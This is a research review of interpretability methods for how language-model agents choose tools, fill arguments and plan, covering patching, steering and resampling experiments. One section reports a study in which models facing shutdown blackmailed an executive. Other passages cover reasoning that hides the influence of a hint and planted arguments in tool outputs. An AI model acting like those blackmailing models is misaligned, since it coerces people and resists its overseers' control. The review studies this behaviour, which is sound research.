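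To test how much the meaning of the request alone could explain, Wu and colleagues predicted the right tool in two ways. The first compared the model's state with each tool vector and picked the closest. The second did the same with a sentence encoder, a separate model that turns text into a vector, which was given only the request. On MetaTool, a benchmark that offers ten similar tools for each request, the encoder method was right 75% of the time. The method using the model's state was right 72% of the time for Gemma 3 4B, 43% for Qwen 3 4B and 77% for Llama 3.1 8B. Accuracy at predicting the right tool therefore can't show that the state contains anything beyond the meaning of the request.

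A model's mistakes are a better test because the tool it chose differs from the tool the request called for. Gemma made 274 wrong calls on this benchmark. Its state predicted which wrong tool it would name in 156 of them, while the encoder did so in 73. Picking the tool whose description was closest to the request predicted 106. For Llama, the results were nearly the same, with the state predicting 104 of 227 mistakes and the closest description 97. For Qwen, the state did worse than the closest description.

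Another way to reduce the confound is to use a menu whose tools all share a topic. Eleven of the fourteen tools in the airline part of τ-bench, another benchmark of simulated customer service, are specific to flights and bookings. Steering between these eleven produced the full name in 52% of 25 pairs in Gemma 3 4B and 44% in Qwen 3 4B, compared with 70% and 60% over a sample of 50 pairs that also included three general tools such as calculate. Steering still works within one broad topic, although less often. Some of the drop may be due to tools that share a first word, such as the three that begin with "update".

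A linear probe trained on states from real conversations predicted the next airline tool correctly 61% to 89% of the time in five models, against 18% to 42% for a probe trained on random numbers. Because the requests share a topic, the airline menu reduces the confound, but it doesn't remove it, since a customer who wants to cancel a booking still says something different from one who wants to change it.

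### Keeping the request and shuffling the list

Shuffling the list of tools keeps the request the same in both prompts. This works only if the new order changes the model's choice, and order can affect which tool a model picks. In *Advertising to Agents* (2026), two small OpenAI models chose between tools with identical listings and picked the first 72 percentage points more often than the second. *BiasBusters* (2025) controls for a similar effect by running each request with five rotations of the list. On the fifteen-tool menu, the larger models picked the right tool almost regardless of its position, so shuffling would have changed few of their choices. Wu and colleagues used MetaTool's similar tools instead.

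They ran 995 requests under two orders of the same ten tools and kept those where the model's answer changed. They then checked whether the state under each order pointed to the model's answer under that order or under the other. A predictor that knows only the request and the set of tools can't do better than a tie, because both are the same in the two runs. The results at the last layer were as follows.

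| Model | Trials, two per request | State pointed to the answer under its own order | State pointed to the answer under the other order | Passed the preset test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 328 | 172 | 75 | Yes |
| Qwen 3 4B | 326 | 76 | 76 | No |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 252 | 92 | 80 | No |

The preset test also guarded against a simpler explanation, that the model tends to name tools near the top of the list and its state merely records which tools are there. In that case, the state would follow the answer without containing a choice. The test therefore required the state to predict the answer even when that answer came later in the list than its rival. Gemma passed with 57 trials against 31.

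Gemma's state therefore contains something that depends on the order of the list and matches its answer. It could be a decision or a reading of the request that the list has influenced. Qwen's tie doesn't show that it lacks such a state, because these prompts ended before the answer began. When the researchers added the opening of the answer and read the state there, Qwen passed at layer 24, with 128 trials against 77. They chose this position after seeing the first results, so the result needs a new test. Llama failed at both positions.

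Deleting a tool also holds the request fixed. On the fifteen-tool menu, the researchers removed the tool that each request called for and looked at which remaining tool the model named. Llama named a listed replacement for 13 of the 15 requests. Its last-layer state predicted nine of these 13 replacements after the deletion and one before it. Gemma's state predicted seven of 12 replacements after the deletion and three before it, and Qwen's predicted six of 10 after and three before. Here too, the state depends on the menu as well as on the request.

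All these tests read states without patching them. The natural next experiment would copy the last-token state from one order of the list to the other and score the two answers against each other. The last tokens would line up even though the tools in the middle of the prompt would not. This patch would show whether the part of the state that follows the list also causes the choice.

Patching between list orders would answer a narrower question than patching between requests does. Gemma changed its answer on only about one request in six when the list changed, and those are presumably close calls. Shuffling the list also cancels out everything the model does to work out what the user wants, which determines the tool on most requests. In the weather example, reversing the list gave all the credit to the component that responds to position. Patching between list orders may therefore find mainly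 the mechanism that breaks ties. With patching between requests, we include the model's reading of the request but may mistake it for the choice.

### Near and distant rivals

Using a rival tool with a similar function is a compromise, because the two requests then share most of their topic. When Wu and colleagues steered between tools on MetaTool, they divided the tool pairs into thirds by the similarity of the tool vectors. Steering succeeded for 47% to 57% of pairs in the most similar third, depending on the model, and for 67% to 84% in the least similar third.

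In a smaller test of twelve pairs, steering from send_email to send_message failed in every trial on all three models, while steering from a weather tool to a stock tool always succeeded. This contrast exaggerates the effect of similar meaning, because send_email and send_message also share a first word. The names get_weather and fetch_weather are closer in meaning but begin with different words, and steering from the first to the second succeeded in half the trials.

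They didn't vary the distance between tools when they patched components. They averaged all ten pairs together, so we can't tell whether the heads in Gemma's layer 17 distinguish email from messages or only email from weather. Based on the weather example, we would expect patching with distant rivals to highlight components that respond to the topic, and patching with near rivals to isolate those that distinguish similar tools.

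A near rival also makes it more important to check which option the model ends up choosing. Li and Li (2026), in *When Does Correction Become Repair?*, studied a decision with four outcomes: calling a tool, asking for information, answering directly and declining. They steered Qwen3-8B on 87 requests where it had called a tool but should have declined. The model abandoned the call in 52 cases and declined in 38 of them, so 14 requests ended in a different mistake. In the airline and retail tests by Wu and colleagues, 87 of 180 steered calls missed the target. Of those, 26 stayed on the original tool and 17 called a tool named "think". A score that tracked only the original tool, as the component patching did, would have counted these wrong switches as successes.

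### First tokens, full names and averages

Wu and colleagues compared first-token and full-name scores for steering but used only first-token scores for patching. The tool names for a weather request and a news request both start with the token "get", so their logit difference is zero whatever the patch does. The second and third patching experiments therefore can't measure any effect on the twelve pairs among the "get" tools.

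One solution is to measure at the first token where the names differ, so that the shared word no longer hides the choice. One steering test did this by adding the shared token to the prompt and building new vectors at that position. Steering at the last layer then switched the choice among the "get" tools in 36 of 36 trials in Gemma and Qwen and 31 in Llama. Steering at the middle layers switched it in 0, 13 and 12 trials, respectively. Nobody has yet patched components at this later position.

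In a further experiment, the researchers replaced the last-token state of a tool request with that of a greeting, which served as the counterfactual prompt. Averaged over five pairs, the effect on Gemma's top token rose from 3.4 logits at layer 15 to 10.7 at the last layer. This average suggests that the choice forms late, but two of the five pairs had their largest effect at layer 15 or 16. A greeting calls for no tool, so the effect also includes whatever makes tool names likely in general, and the size of that contribution may vary between pairs.

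Work on simpler tasks gives more reason to look at pairs separately. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) found a circuit for each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The sentence templates fell into two groups, and circuits from different groups shared almost no connections. In one case, patching a circuit that favoured plural verbs on one prompt made the model favour singular verbs on another. The method of averaging can also matter. Méloux and colleagues got an almost entirely different circuit when they replaced a sum over prompts with a median and changed the baseline at the same time.

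Finding different circuits for different pairs of tools wouldn't by itself show that the model uses different mechanisms, since Bayat Makou and colleagues found that dissimilar circuits could substitute for each other. They recommend repeating the search and keeping only the connections that most searches select. For a tool menu, the equivalent would be to find the important components for each pair of tools and test them on other pairs.

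The fifteen-tool menu is small enough to patch every ordered pair of tools. Gemma 3 4B has 272 attention heads and 34 MLPs, so patching each of them for all 210 pairs would take 64,260 runs on short prompts. If the analyst saved every tool's logit, these runs would be enough to compare near and distant rivals, which the present averages over ten pairs don't allow.

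## Which argument: retrieving one value among many

After a model writes a tool's name, it has to fill in the arguments. With fifteen tools on the menu, the name has fourteen possible foils, but a free-text argument such as a city has no fixed list of alternatives. A value often takes several tokens, and two dates in the same month may differ only in the last token. The arguments also depend on the tool's name, so a patch that switches the tool usually changes them too.

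Values also differ in where they come from. A model can copy a city from the request, work out a date from "next Friday" or reuse the output of an earlier tool. *Judges Follow the Reference* (2026), which studies how well models check tool calls, distinguishes five ways a value can derive from the conversation and the tool's schema, including from a default stated in the parameter's description. Some values have no source. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) counts a value as fabricated if the user never supplied it, even when the guess is a valid date. Changing a city in the request is a good way to trace a copied value, but it may have no effect on a fabricated one.

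### One booking and three contrasts

Suppose a user writes "Book a flight from Oslo to Rome, leaving on 3 May and returning on 10 May". The model has so far written the tool's name, the parameter "destination" and the quotation mark that opens its value. Assume each city is a single token and the destination is the first argument. The analyst can change the value, its place in the request or the parameter name.

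| What changes | Counterfactual | Right value there | What a patch can locate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | The request names Lima instead of Rome | Lima | States that carry the identity of the city |
| Place | The request reads "to Rome from Oslo" | Rome | States that carry the city's position |
| Parameter name | The call so far ends in "origin" | Oslo | States that depend on which parameter the model is filling in |

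For the first contrast, Lima is the natural alternative to Rome. The two cities occupy the same place in their respective requests, so a state that encodes "the second city" is identical in both runs, and patching it has no effect. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) describes patching between such runs as changing which value fills a role. Patching with state differences predicted from that description gave almost the same results as ordinary patching.

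Changing only the order of the cities leaves Rome as the right answer, so the analyst has to use Oslo as the foil. Suppose the analyst takes the state just before the value in the reordered run and copies it into the clean run. If this state encodes "the first city", the model will write Oslo. If it encodes "Rome" or "the destination", the model will still write Rome.

Changing the parameter name but not the request makes Oslo the new answer. However, the copied state could encode "the first city", "the origin" or "Oslo", and any of these would make the model write Oslo. The patch can show where the parameter name takes effect, but not how the model uses it to find the city.

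The dates allow the same three contrasts. But if the tool requires the format 2026-05-03, the two dates are identical up to the day, so the first token can't distinguish them, as with the tool names that begin with "get". The model also has to infer the year, which the user never mentioned.

### Arguments after a switched tool name

The steering experiments in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* also recorded the arguments that models wrote after the tool's name. When steering switched "Set alarm for 7am" to the directions tool, Gemma 3 4B made up its arguments, asking for a route from "current location" to "nearest hospital". When steering switched a weather request to the search tool, the model adapted the content of the request and searched for "weather in Tokyo". The researchers selected these examples because the arguments had changed, so they don't show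 how often steering changes the arguments.

The researchers measured how often the arguments fit the new tool for 30 pairs of tools. They compared steering with writing the target tool's name into the call and letting the model continue. The table gives the percentage of calls that matched the tool's schema.

| Condition | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen 3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tool, no steering | 87 | 60 | 90 |
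| Target name supplied | 70 | 27 | 53 |
| Steered to target | 70 | 23 | 43 |
| Target name supplied, parameters renamed p1, p2 and so on | 10 | 0 | 30 |

Supplying the name did about as well as steering. In Llama, each method gave 13 correct calls on the 23 pairs where steering switched the tool, so the gap between them disappears on those pairs. The name alone can account for the change, so the steering direction need not contain anything about arguments. The drop after renaming suggests that models rely on familiar parameter names when they fill in a call.

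Wu and colleagues also tried to steer an argument's value in Gemma 3 4B. They kept the tool fixed and added a direction meant to turn "Tokyo" into "Paris", but no argument changed in any of 30 trials. This is weak evidence that arguments resist steering, because the researchers added the direction at the last prompt token, before the tool's name. A last-layer change there can't affect the arguments directly, and a change at an earlier layer would have to influence a value several tokens later, while the request still contained "Tokyo". The researchers note that nobody has tested an intervention at the argument's own position.

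### Where to patch and what to hold fixed

A better experiment would put the tool's name and the parameter's name in both prompts, so that both runs reach the value at the same point. Otherwise, a patch that switches the call from booking a flight to searching the web would be mistaken for a change of destination. The analyst can then patch the city in the request, the parameter name and the token just before the value, and measure the first token where the two values differ.

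Arguments written earlier in the call can affect how the model finds a later one. If the model writes the origin first, "Oslo" appears in both the request and the call before the model reaches the destination. The model could then find Rome by avoiding the repeated city, much as GPT-2 small avoids the repeated name in the Mary-and-John task. The origin can be held fixed when the counterfactual request replaces Rome with Lima, but not when it swaps the two cities, because the origin in the call would then be wrong.

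Values that share a first word need the same treatment as tool names that share one. If the request names San Francisco and the counterfactual names San Diego, the analyst has to add "San" to both calls and patch at that token.

### Linking a value to its owner

To fill in the destination, a model has to link each city to its role. Researchers call this binding and usually study it with lists such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie". According to Wong and colleagues, Feng and Steinhardt proposed in 2024 that a model gives both members of a pair the same abstract ID, which it can later use to retrieve one from the other. Later studies argued that the model finds the pair's position in the list and retrieves the answer from there, similar to one account of how models answer multiple-choice questions.

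*Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tests whether position is enough to retrieve the answer. It considers three mechanisms for answering "What does Ann love?". A positional mechanism stores the position of Ann's pair in the list. A lexical mechanism stores "Ann" and looks up the item paired with that name. A reflexive mechanism stores a pointer to the answer's own token, which the model has yet to retrieve.

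In their clean prompt, Ann loves ale, Joe jam, Pete pie and Tim tea, in that order, and the question is what Tim loves. For the counterfactual, they asked what Ann loves and also rearranged the list, so that Joe loves ale, Ann pie, Pete jam and Tim tea. An ordinary counterfactual would change only the question. They copied the residual stream at the last token from the counterfactual run into the clean run. The table shows what the model should answer under each mechanism.

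| Mechanism | What the copied state carries | Answer with the ordinary counterfactual | Answer with the rearranged list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positional | The number of Ann's pair | ale | jam |
| Lexical | "Ann" | ale | ale |
| Reflexive | A pointer to the answer | ale | pie |
| None of these | Nothing that affects the answer | tea | tea |

All three mechanisms predict "ale" with the ordinary counterfactual, so testing more prompts of this kind wouldn't help tell them apart. With the rearranged list, each mechanism predicts a different word, so the model's answer shows which one had the most influence.

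Because "pie" is also the correct answer to the counterfactual question, the patch could have copied the word itself instead of a pointer to it. To test this, the researchers replaced "pie" in the counterfactual with "cod", which appears nowhere in the clean prompt. A pointer to "cod" would have no target there, but a copy of the word would still make the model answer "cod". The model didn't answer "cod" when they patched the last layer before retrieval, but it did when they patched one layer later. The earlier state therefore carries a pointer, and the later result rules out the explanation that the model avoids words missing from its prompt.

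### What changes in longer lists

Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran these patches on nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They used two tasks for all nine models and ten tasks for two of them. In lists of 20 groups, the positional mechanism determined nearly all the answers when it pointed to the first or last group. In the middle of the list, it accounted for only about 20% of answers in Gemma 2 2B. Many answers that none of the mechanisms predicted came from groups close to the predicted position, which suggests that the model represents the position only roughly.

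The other two mechanisms mattered more in the middle, and their balance depended on word order. The model relied mainly on the reflexive mechanism when the answer came first in its group, and on the lexical one when the answer came last. The researchers attribute this to the models reading from left to right. In "Tim loves tea", the state at "tea" can record that it belongs to Tim, but the state at "Tim" can't contain anything about tea.

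They then fitted a formula for the logit of the answer in group i:

logit(i) = w_pos · N(i; p, σ) + w_lex · [i = l] + w_ref · [i = r]

Here p, l and r are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to. N is a bell curve centred on p, and its width σ depends on p. Each bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. The weights w_lex and w_ref can vary with the group.

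On one task in Gemma 2 2B, the formula's predictions had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's output distributions, on a scale from 0 to 1. A formula that used only an exact position scored 0.44, worse than the 0.50 for treating all groups as equally likely. A formula with all three mechanisms but an exact position scored 0.85. Each distribution was an average over 150 patches, so 0.95 doesn't mean that the formula predicts 95% of individual answers.

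Earlier studies that explained retrieval by position alone had mostly used two or three groups. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used 3 to 20 and found that as the list grew, position stayed reliable at both ends but became less reliable in the middle. When they inserted about 10,000 tokens of filler sentences between the groups, the lexical mechanism had less influence, and the positional signal almost disappeared in the first half of the list, except for the first group.

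If agents retrieve arguments in a similar way, a request with two cities is a poor test case. Position alone could appear to explain the choice, even if it would not explain the choice in a long conversation that mentions twenty cities.

### From lists to tool calls

The binding experiments are retrieval tasks in which the question repeats a word from the list and the answer is another word from the same list. In a tool call, by contrast, the parameter name "destination" may not appear in the request, and the model may have to reformat or infer the value. If the prompt doesn't contain the value, there is no value token for a pointer to refer to.

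The design could still work for copied arguments, but it needs at least four candidate values. Suppose a clean request sends Ann to Rome, Joe to Lima, Pete to Cairo and Tim to Oslo, and the call so far names Tim as the passenger. The counterfactual sends Joe to Rome, Ann to Cairo, Pete to Lima and Tim to Oslo, and its call names Ann. If the analyst copies the state just before the destination into the clean run, the positional mechanism would produce Lima, the lexical one Rome and the reflexive one Cairo. The model will still write Oslo if the copied state has no effect.

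No published study seems to run this experiment, or to patch between two tool requests that differ only in the value of one argument. Some studies have read information about arguments from hidden states. Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues, in *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection* (2026), detected faulty tool calls, including wrong parameters, with up to 86.4% accuracy. Sun and Kazakov, in *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams* (2026), trained a probe to identify which earlier calls a later call depends on. The probe scored about 0.87, where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.83 for a classifier that used only text overlap, tool names and positions. But they later reported that patching had left the calls unchanged, so the model may not use this information in the form that the probe reads.

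However, interventions on hidden states can affect arguments. One intervention in *Readable Before Actionable* (2026) reduced the use of arguments that an attacker had planted in a tool's output from 88.2% to 12.4%.

*From Target Selection to Condition Reuse* (Sun and Kazakov, 2026) intervened on the choice between several valid-looking values. Qwen3.5-27B was given eight options and had to fill in the ID of the cheapest eligible one. Eligibility depended on a rule, such as which permissions the user's profile granted. Sun and Kazakov trained vectors that, when added to an earlier state, made the model pick the ID that would be right under a different profile or condition. On the menus used in training, one set of vectors raised the number of correct IDs from 35 to 119 out of 128.

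They then kept the same IDs but reassigned the costs and eligibility facts, so that the ID from training, the right answer under the old condition and the right answer under the new condition were three different IDs. Correct answers under the new condition fell from 37 to 30 out of 128, while choices of the ID from training rose from 6 to 33. The vectors had therefore learned, at least in part, to promote particular IDs. This couldn't be seen on the training menus, where promoting the ID and applying the new condition led to the same answer.

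In another experiment, the researchers replaced the model's states at the text listing a profile's permissions with states from a prompt that listed different permissions. On 64 menus, this patch at layer 15 raised the number of correct IDs from 8 to 18, compared with 33 when the prompt contained the new permissions. The same patch corrected 50 of 64 yes-or-no judgments about the permissions. The patch influenced answers to a direct question much more than the choice of argument, although the model often chose the wrong ID even with the new permissions in its prompt. At layer 31, which the researchers had chosen for their main test, the patch had almost no effect on either.

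In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) patched states that affect a whole command, "mv" followed by a file name. Their agent was supposed to move log files only if the files were unlocked. The two prompts in a pair differed in one word, which specified whether a particular file was locked at the start. The researchers copied states from the locked run into the unlocked run and measured the log-probability of moving that file.

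Patching states in the history after the changed word reproduced up to 0.57 of the difference in Qwen3-8B and 0.39 in Qwen3.5-9B. When the prompt instead asked whether the file was locked, most of the effect in the middle layers came from the question's tokens. An analyst who located the fact by asking a question could therefore patch the wrong tokens when studying the command. The command score also has no foil, so it doesn't show which other command gained.

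In a second set of pairs, a later event reversed the lock without stating its new value. In 53 of 122 pairs, Qwen3-8B's command probabilities and its answers to the question both matched the outdated value. For these pairs, patching the history reproduced 0.81 of the difference in the command score, so the patch located states through which the outdated value affected the command.

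## Plan steps and long reasoning: comparing whole responses

A tool name or a city takes a few tokens, but a step in an agent's plan can take a sentence or more. Suppose a user asks an agent to arrange a trip to Rome. In one run the agent writes "First I'll check the flight prices", and in another it writes "Before anything else, let me see what flights cost". A logit difference at the first token where these responses differ would measure only wording, but it would measure the plan if the second response instead began "First I'll check the hotels".

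Models usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so the same prompt can lead to different responses. If an analyst edits the prompt and the response changes, it might have changed without the edit. If two responses differ in length, their token positions no longer line up, so there is no obvious position to copy a state to.

Researchers have kept the response fixed while changing the prompt. They have also replaced one step and sampled many continuations, and tested many prompt edits until one changed the behaviour.

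### One response after two prompts

Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, studied how a user's opinion affects a model's reasoning. They gave the model posts in which people describe a conflict they were involved in, and asked it whether the poster was in the wrong. The two prompts differed in one sentence between the post and the question, in which the user suggested that the poster was in the wrong.

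The suggestion lowered accuracy from 76.2% to 72.6% in Gemma-4-E4B and from 72.3% to 62.5% in an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. A keyword search with manual checks found that 4 of 500 Gemma responses and 113 of 500 DeepSeek responses acknowledged the suggestion, although it may have missed some.

The researchers sampled one response to each prompt. They then ran the model over each response twice, once after each prompt, without generating new text. Because the response was the same in both runs, they could compare the next-token probabilities at every position. Their score was the KL divergence averaged over those positions.

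To look for the internal states behind the difference, they trained an edit module. This is a small network that reads the residual stream at one middle layer and adds a vector to it at each token position. Its training goal was to make the next-token probabilities after one prompt match those after the other, and the researchers measured its success as

recovery = 1 − (divergence with the edits / divergence without the edits)

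If the edits reduce the average divergence from 0.10 to 0.06, for example, recovery is 40%.

They also trained a version to reproduce the other run's internal states instead of its outputs. This version matched the middle-layer states more closely but recovered less of the difference in output (20.4% compared with 47.8% in the DeepSeek model). In Gemma its recovery was negative, meaning the edits left the outputs further from the target than they were without edits. An edit can evidently bring a state close to its target overall and still miss the parts that later layers use.

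However, the comparison between the two versions is uneven. The output-matching module could edit every token, including those in the post, while the state-matching module could edit only those from the question onwards. The post comes before the suggestion, so its states are identical in both runs. Editing them creates a difference that doesn't occur in the model itself, so the output-matching module can produce the right output through a mechanism the model doesn't use.

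Im and colleagues therefore used the module only to generate hypotheses, which they tested with ordinary patching. They first estimated how much each edit contributed to the recovery, using a method that averages gradients between no edit and the full edit. To check the estimates, they removed ten edits from each response, one at a time. The median rank correlation between estimated and measured effects was 0.58 in Gemma and 0.68 in the DeepSeek model. Using only the size of the edit as the estimate gave 0.36 and 0.53. The most important edits were often at the question or at filler tokens such as indentation, line breaks and punctuation.

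The researchers then copied the model's own states at these tokens from one run into the other. Patching the filler tokens alone recovered 11.4% of the divergence in Gemma, and patching the question alone recovered 11.3% in the DeepSeek model. Patching both groups recovered 16.2% in Gemma and 19.3% in the DeepSeek model. These recoveries were about 2.3 to 8.1 times those from patching the same number of random tokens.

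The filler tokens carry some of the suggestion's influence, which reading the response would not reveal. But more than 80% of the divergence remains. Some of it may come from later layers that attend directly to the suggestion, which the patches leave in place. Patching every token from the question onwards would show the most that any patch of these tokens at this layer could recover, which would make recoveries of 16% or 19% easier to interpret.

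The question also repeats most of the suggestion's words, including "the author" and "in the wrong". Attention heads that match repeated text might carry information from the suggestion to the question because of this overlap alone. Rewording the suggestion, for example as "I think they behaved badly", would test whether the question still matters without this overlap.

### Influence that passes through the text

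Fixing the response lets the analyst measure how the prompt affects each next token given the text so far, but it leaves out any influence that passes through that text. Suppose the suggestion raises the chance that the model writes a harsh sentence about the author from 20% to 60%. After a harsh sentence the model finds the author in the wrong 90% of the time, and otherwise 30% of the time, whether or not the prompt contains the suggestion. The suggestion then raises the share of "in the wrong" verdicts from 42% to 66%. But if the response is fixed, the harsh sentence is either in both runs or in neither, so the two prompts give the same probabilities at the verdict and differ only earlier, at the point where the model either starts the harsh sentence or doesn't.

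Averaging over positions also gives the verdict no more weight than any other token, so in a long response the recovery score mostly measures changes in wording.

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) measured how reasoning text influences the answer by keeping the prompt fixed and changing the reasoning. They gave a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. For each of 40 questions where the hint worked, they chose one piece of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They cut this reasoning off after each sentence in turn, added the truncated text to a prompt without the hint, and sampled 100 continuations. They compare this method to activation patching, with text in place of internal states.

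The more of the hinted reasoning Macar and colleagues transplanted, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The rise was usually gradual, without a jump at any one sentence. They conclude that the hint nudges many small choices, such as which facts to recall and whether to reconsider. The word "Wait", which often marks a change of mind, was 30% less common in hinted responses.

The researchers selected reasoning that ended in the hinted answer, which weakens this evidence. Reasoning that leads to an answer should make that answer more likely as it goes on, whatever caused the model to write it. A useful control would transplant reasoning that reached the same wrong answer without a hint. If the hint adds a bias of its own, the two curves should differ.

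### Replacing one step and sampling again

The transplants measure the combined effect of all the sentences up to a point. To measure the effect of one sentence, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, sampled 100 continuations that kept the sentence and 100 in which the model wrote a new sentence in its place. They discarded replacements that meant nearly the same as the original, then compared the final answers:

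importance = KL(answers after a different sentence ‖ answers after the original sentence)

The baseline is whatever else the model might have written at that point. The method compares only how often each final answer occurs, so token positions don't have to line up. However, it needs a rule for deciding when two sentences differ in meaning. Bogdan and colleagues used a separate model to convert sentences to vectors, and counted two sentences as different if their similarity was below the median for all pairs in the dataset.

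They applied this to 20 solutions to ten difficult mathematics problems, again using a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. They also tried an older measure, which interrupts the model before and after each sentence and makes it answer immediately. Immediate answers changed most after calculations, while resampling scores were highest for sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt about earlier work.

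For example, one problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasons that five digits with four bits each make 20 bits, but the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits, so the answer is 19. In sentence 13, the model decides to convert the number to decimal and then to binary, which eventually gives it the right answer. Accuracy in the resampled continuations rises sharply at this sentence. Immediate answers don't reveal its importance, because the model has chosen a better method but hasn't done the calculation yet.

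Resampling suits plan steps better, because a plan has its effect through what the model does next. Resampling may assign a low score to an essential calculation, because a model with a plan will usually redo the calculation if the analyst removes the first attempt.

### When a removed step comes back

Similarly, if an analyst removes a plan step such as "First I'll check the flight prices", the model may write it again two sentences later. The final result then barely changes, so the step looks unimportant. To handle this, Macar and colleagues resampled again whenever similar content reappeared and counted how many rounds this took. They then measured importance using only the continuations that never returned to the idea.

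They tested this on a scenario in which a model that handles company email learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. For each of four models, they collected 20 responses that ended in blackmail. When they replaced each sentence only once, all sentence types had similar importance. When they kept the sentence's content out of the whole response, sentences in which the model planned the blackmail stood out, while statements about the model's survival had almost no effect, with a divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003.

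The high score for planning is partly a result of how the measure works, because removing every sentence that resembles a plan to threaten the executive leaves few ways of reaching a threat. The low score for self-preservation is more informative, because the decision hardly changed even when self-preservation statements were completely absent. But that score applies only to what the models wrote, and Macar and colleagues acknowledge that a model's internal states may not match its text.

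The source of a replacement sentence also matters. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences that expressed doubt, ethical concerns or other reasons to hold back. They wrote some of these sentences themselves or took them from other responses. They sampled others from the model at the insertion point and kept those with the intended meaning. The table shows how the text near the insertion changed.

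| Inserted sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: plan changed | Whistleblowing: no effect | Whistleblowing: plan changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 14.0% | 78.5% |
| From another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 25.7% | 70.5% |
| Same model, another response | 27.6% | 62.0% | 17.8% | 77.8% |
| Sampled at that point | 11.4% | 67.4% | 7.1% | 87.4% |

The model ignored sentences sampled from itself least often, but in the blackmail scenario these sampled sentences changed the nearby plan only slightly more often than handwritten ones did. The final outcomes differed more. Sampled sentences cut blackmail or whistleblowing by up to 100% in some cases, while handwritten and borrowed ones had effects close to zero. Handwritten text resembles a noise or zero baseline because the model may respond to its oddness as well as its meaning.

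Testing every sentence this way takes a lot of compute. The solutions that Bogdan and colleagues studied averaged 144 sentences, so generating 100 continuations for each sentence would take about 14,400 partial responses per solution.

For a study of job applications, Macar and colleagues used a method that needs less compute and also handles differences in wording. They sampled 500 responses for each version of an application, resampled only once from each sentence, and grouped sentences with similar meanings. They could then average the effect of a statement, such as that the applicant's last job was more senior, over all the ways the model expressed it. The same method would suit an agent's plan steps, although the grouping would determine which plans count as the same.

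### From important sentences to internal states

Resampling identifies the text that matters but not the components that use it. To connect the two, Bogdan and colleagues kept a response fixed, blocked all attention to one sentence, and measured how much the token probabilities in each later sentence changed. The average rank correlation with the resampling results was only 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some disagreement is expected because blocking attention measures a sentence's direct effect on a later one, while resampling also includes effects that pass through the sentences in between. The researchers note that blocking attention also puts the model in an unusual state.

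Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, patched between responses of different lengths. Qwen2.5-0.5B answered a simple arithmetic problem twice, once with step-by-step reasoning and once directly. Both responses contained the phrase "The answer is", which gave the researchers a shared position. They copied each attention head's output from every token of the reasoning, one at a time, to the position after this phrase in the direct response.

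Patching single heads had no meaningful effect, so the researchers patched many together. They grouped the reasoning tokens by part of speech, picked the three best heads for each group, and inserted the outputs of all the selected heads at once. On 32 problems, this moved the probabilities for the first answer token closer to those in the run with reasoning.

As a control, they patched in states from the model's reasoning about an unrelated question. This also moved the output towards the reasoned run, but less, while random vectors didn't help. The unrelated reasoning contains neither the numbers nor the answer of the target problem, so at least part of the effect must be general. It could come from a state that supports reasoning, as Dura and colleagues suggest, or from something simpler, such as the format of an answer that follows an explanation. The prompts also differed in their worked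 examples, so the patch may carry some of that difference.

The stronger effect of reasoning about the same question is also ambiguous. By the end of its reasoning, the model has usually written the answer down. States from these late tokens can contain the answer itself, so copying them could improve the direct response without transferring any of the calculation.

Zeroing the selected heads while the model reasoned cut correct answers from 21 of 32 to 0, while zeroing random heads cut them to 12. When the model answered directly, the choice of heads made little difference, with 4 correct after zeroing the selected heads and 5 after zeroing random ones. The selected heads therefore matter for producing a reasoned answer, but this may be because they keep the response on task and in the expected format, since the failures included omitting the phrase before the answer and mixing in content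 from the worked example.

### Decisions that precede the reasoning

If a model settles on an action before it starts to reason, patching the reasoning would miss the decision. The verb-pair experiments avoided this by switching reasoning off. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) left it on and trained linear probes to predict whether Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B would call a tool. Just before the first reasoning token, the best probe scored above 0.90 on both models and both benchmarks, where 0.5 is chance. Accuracy dropped early in the reasoning and was nearly perfect by the end. The early and final predictions agreed more than 80% of the time.

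As with the predictions of tool choice on MetaTool, some of this accuracy may come from clues in the text of the prompt. For example, some prompts in one of the benchmarks may offer no tools, and those are easy to classify.

To test whether the early signal affects the choice, the researchers built a steering direction from the states before the reasoning, again by contrasting prompts that led to a tool call with prompts that didn't. Steering reversed 7% to 79% of decisions, depending on the model and benchmark, while a direction from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed none. For example, when a user asked Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark" and the only tool set the volume, the model normally explained that it couldn't play music, but with steering it reasoned that it should set the volume to 100.

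Esakkiraja and colleagues argue that the written reasoning often justifies a choice the model has already made. But they added the steering direction throughout the prompt and the response, so it influenced the reasoning as the model wrote it. On one benchmark, their strongest setting turned 62% of Qwen3-4B's refusals to call into calls when the model reasoned first, and 29% when it didn't. A steering effect that builds up during the reasoning would explain this difference at least as well as a decision made beforehand.

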